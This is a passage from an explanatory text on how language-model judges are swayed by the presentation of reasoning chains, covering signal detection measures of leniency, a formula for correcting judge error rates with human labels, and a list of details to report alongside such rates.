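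Strong judges could be misled too. Every judge accepted more answers when the chains came from DeepSeek-V3.1. Presentation also affected the verdicts, even when the answers stayed the same. Adding four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of Qwen3-8B's chains lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%. Adding them to the end lowered it only to 39.2%.

Cai and colleagues found a similar effect with images. They gave 14 models a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with a plain justification and 28.6% with a chain of thought. But two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given explanations.

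Accuracy nearly concealed the change. It fell by less than two points, because the judges also stopped rejecting some right answers. To separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers rejected, R is the share of right answers rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means judges are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means they are more willing to accept answers. Using the average rates, c falls from about −0.46 to −0.84 with a plain justification, while d′ changes only from 0.54 to 0.61. The judges became more lenient, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change.

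Judges became slightly stricter when the explanation was generic text that didn't support the answer, and much stricter when it was taken from another question. Telling a judge to be conservative, or to work out its own answer first, made it better at rejecting wrong answers on average, but the effect varied between models.

Researchers can correct for a judge's mistakes if people label a random part of the same sample. Let r be the share of chains the judge accepts, s the share of valid chains it accepts, and f the share of invalid chains it accepts. The share of valid chains is then

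(r − f) / (s − f)

The correction can be large. In the Qwen3-8B results, which concern right and wrong answers rather than valid and invalid chains, the judge accepted 95.7% of right answers and 85.7% of wrong ones when it saw the chains, or 88.0% overall. The formula corrects this to (0.880 − 0.857)/(0.957 − 0.857), or 23%, which is the true rate of right answers.

Such a correction is sensitive to small errors when the judge barely distinguishes the two groups. The denominator here is only 0.10, so a one-point error in the estimate of f would shift the result by about eight points. The human labels also have to come from the same kind of chain, because more fluent chains could change both s and f. If the human labels are unreliable, as the "invalid" marks in the audio study seem to be, their errors will carry into the result.

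### What to publish with a rate

To let readers interpret a rate, researchers should give:

- the exact question and scale, and whether annotators saw the correct answer;
- how chains entered the sample, including any filter, and how many accompanied right and wrong answers;
- the count at every stage, such as 200, 190, 150 and 60;
- the number of different chains and annotators, the rule for combining votes, and an interval that allows for repeated ratings;
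- agreement before any discussion, with the counts for each combination of labels;
- which meaning of "helpful" they used, with results from a condition without the chain if they claim an effect on people or models;
- for a language-model judge, its error rates on valid and invalid chains separately, checked against people.
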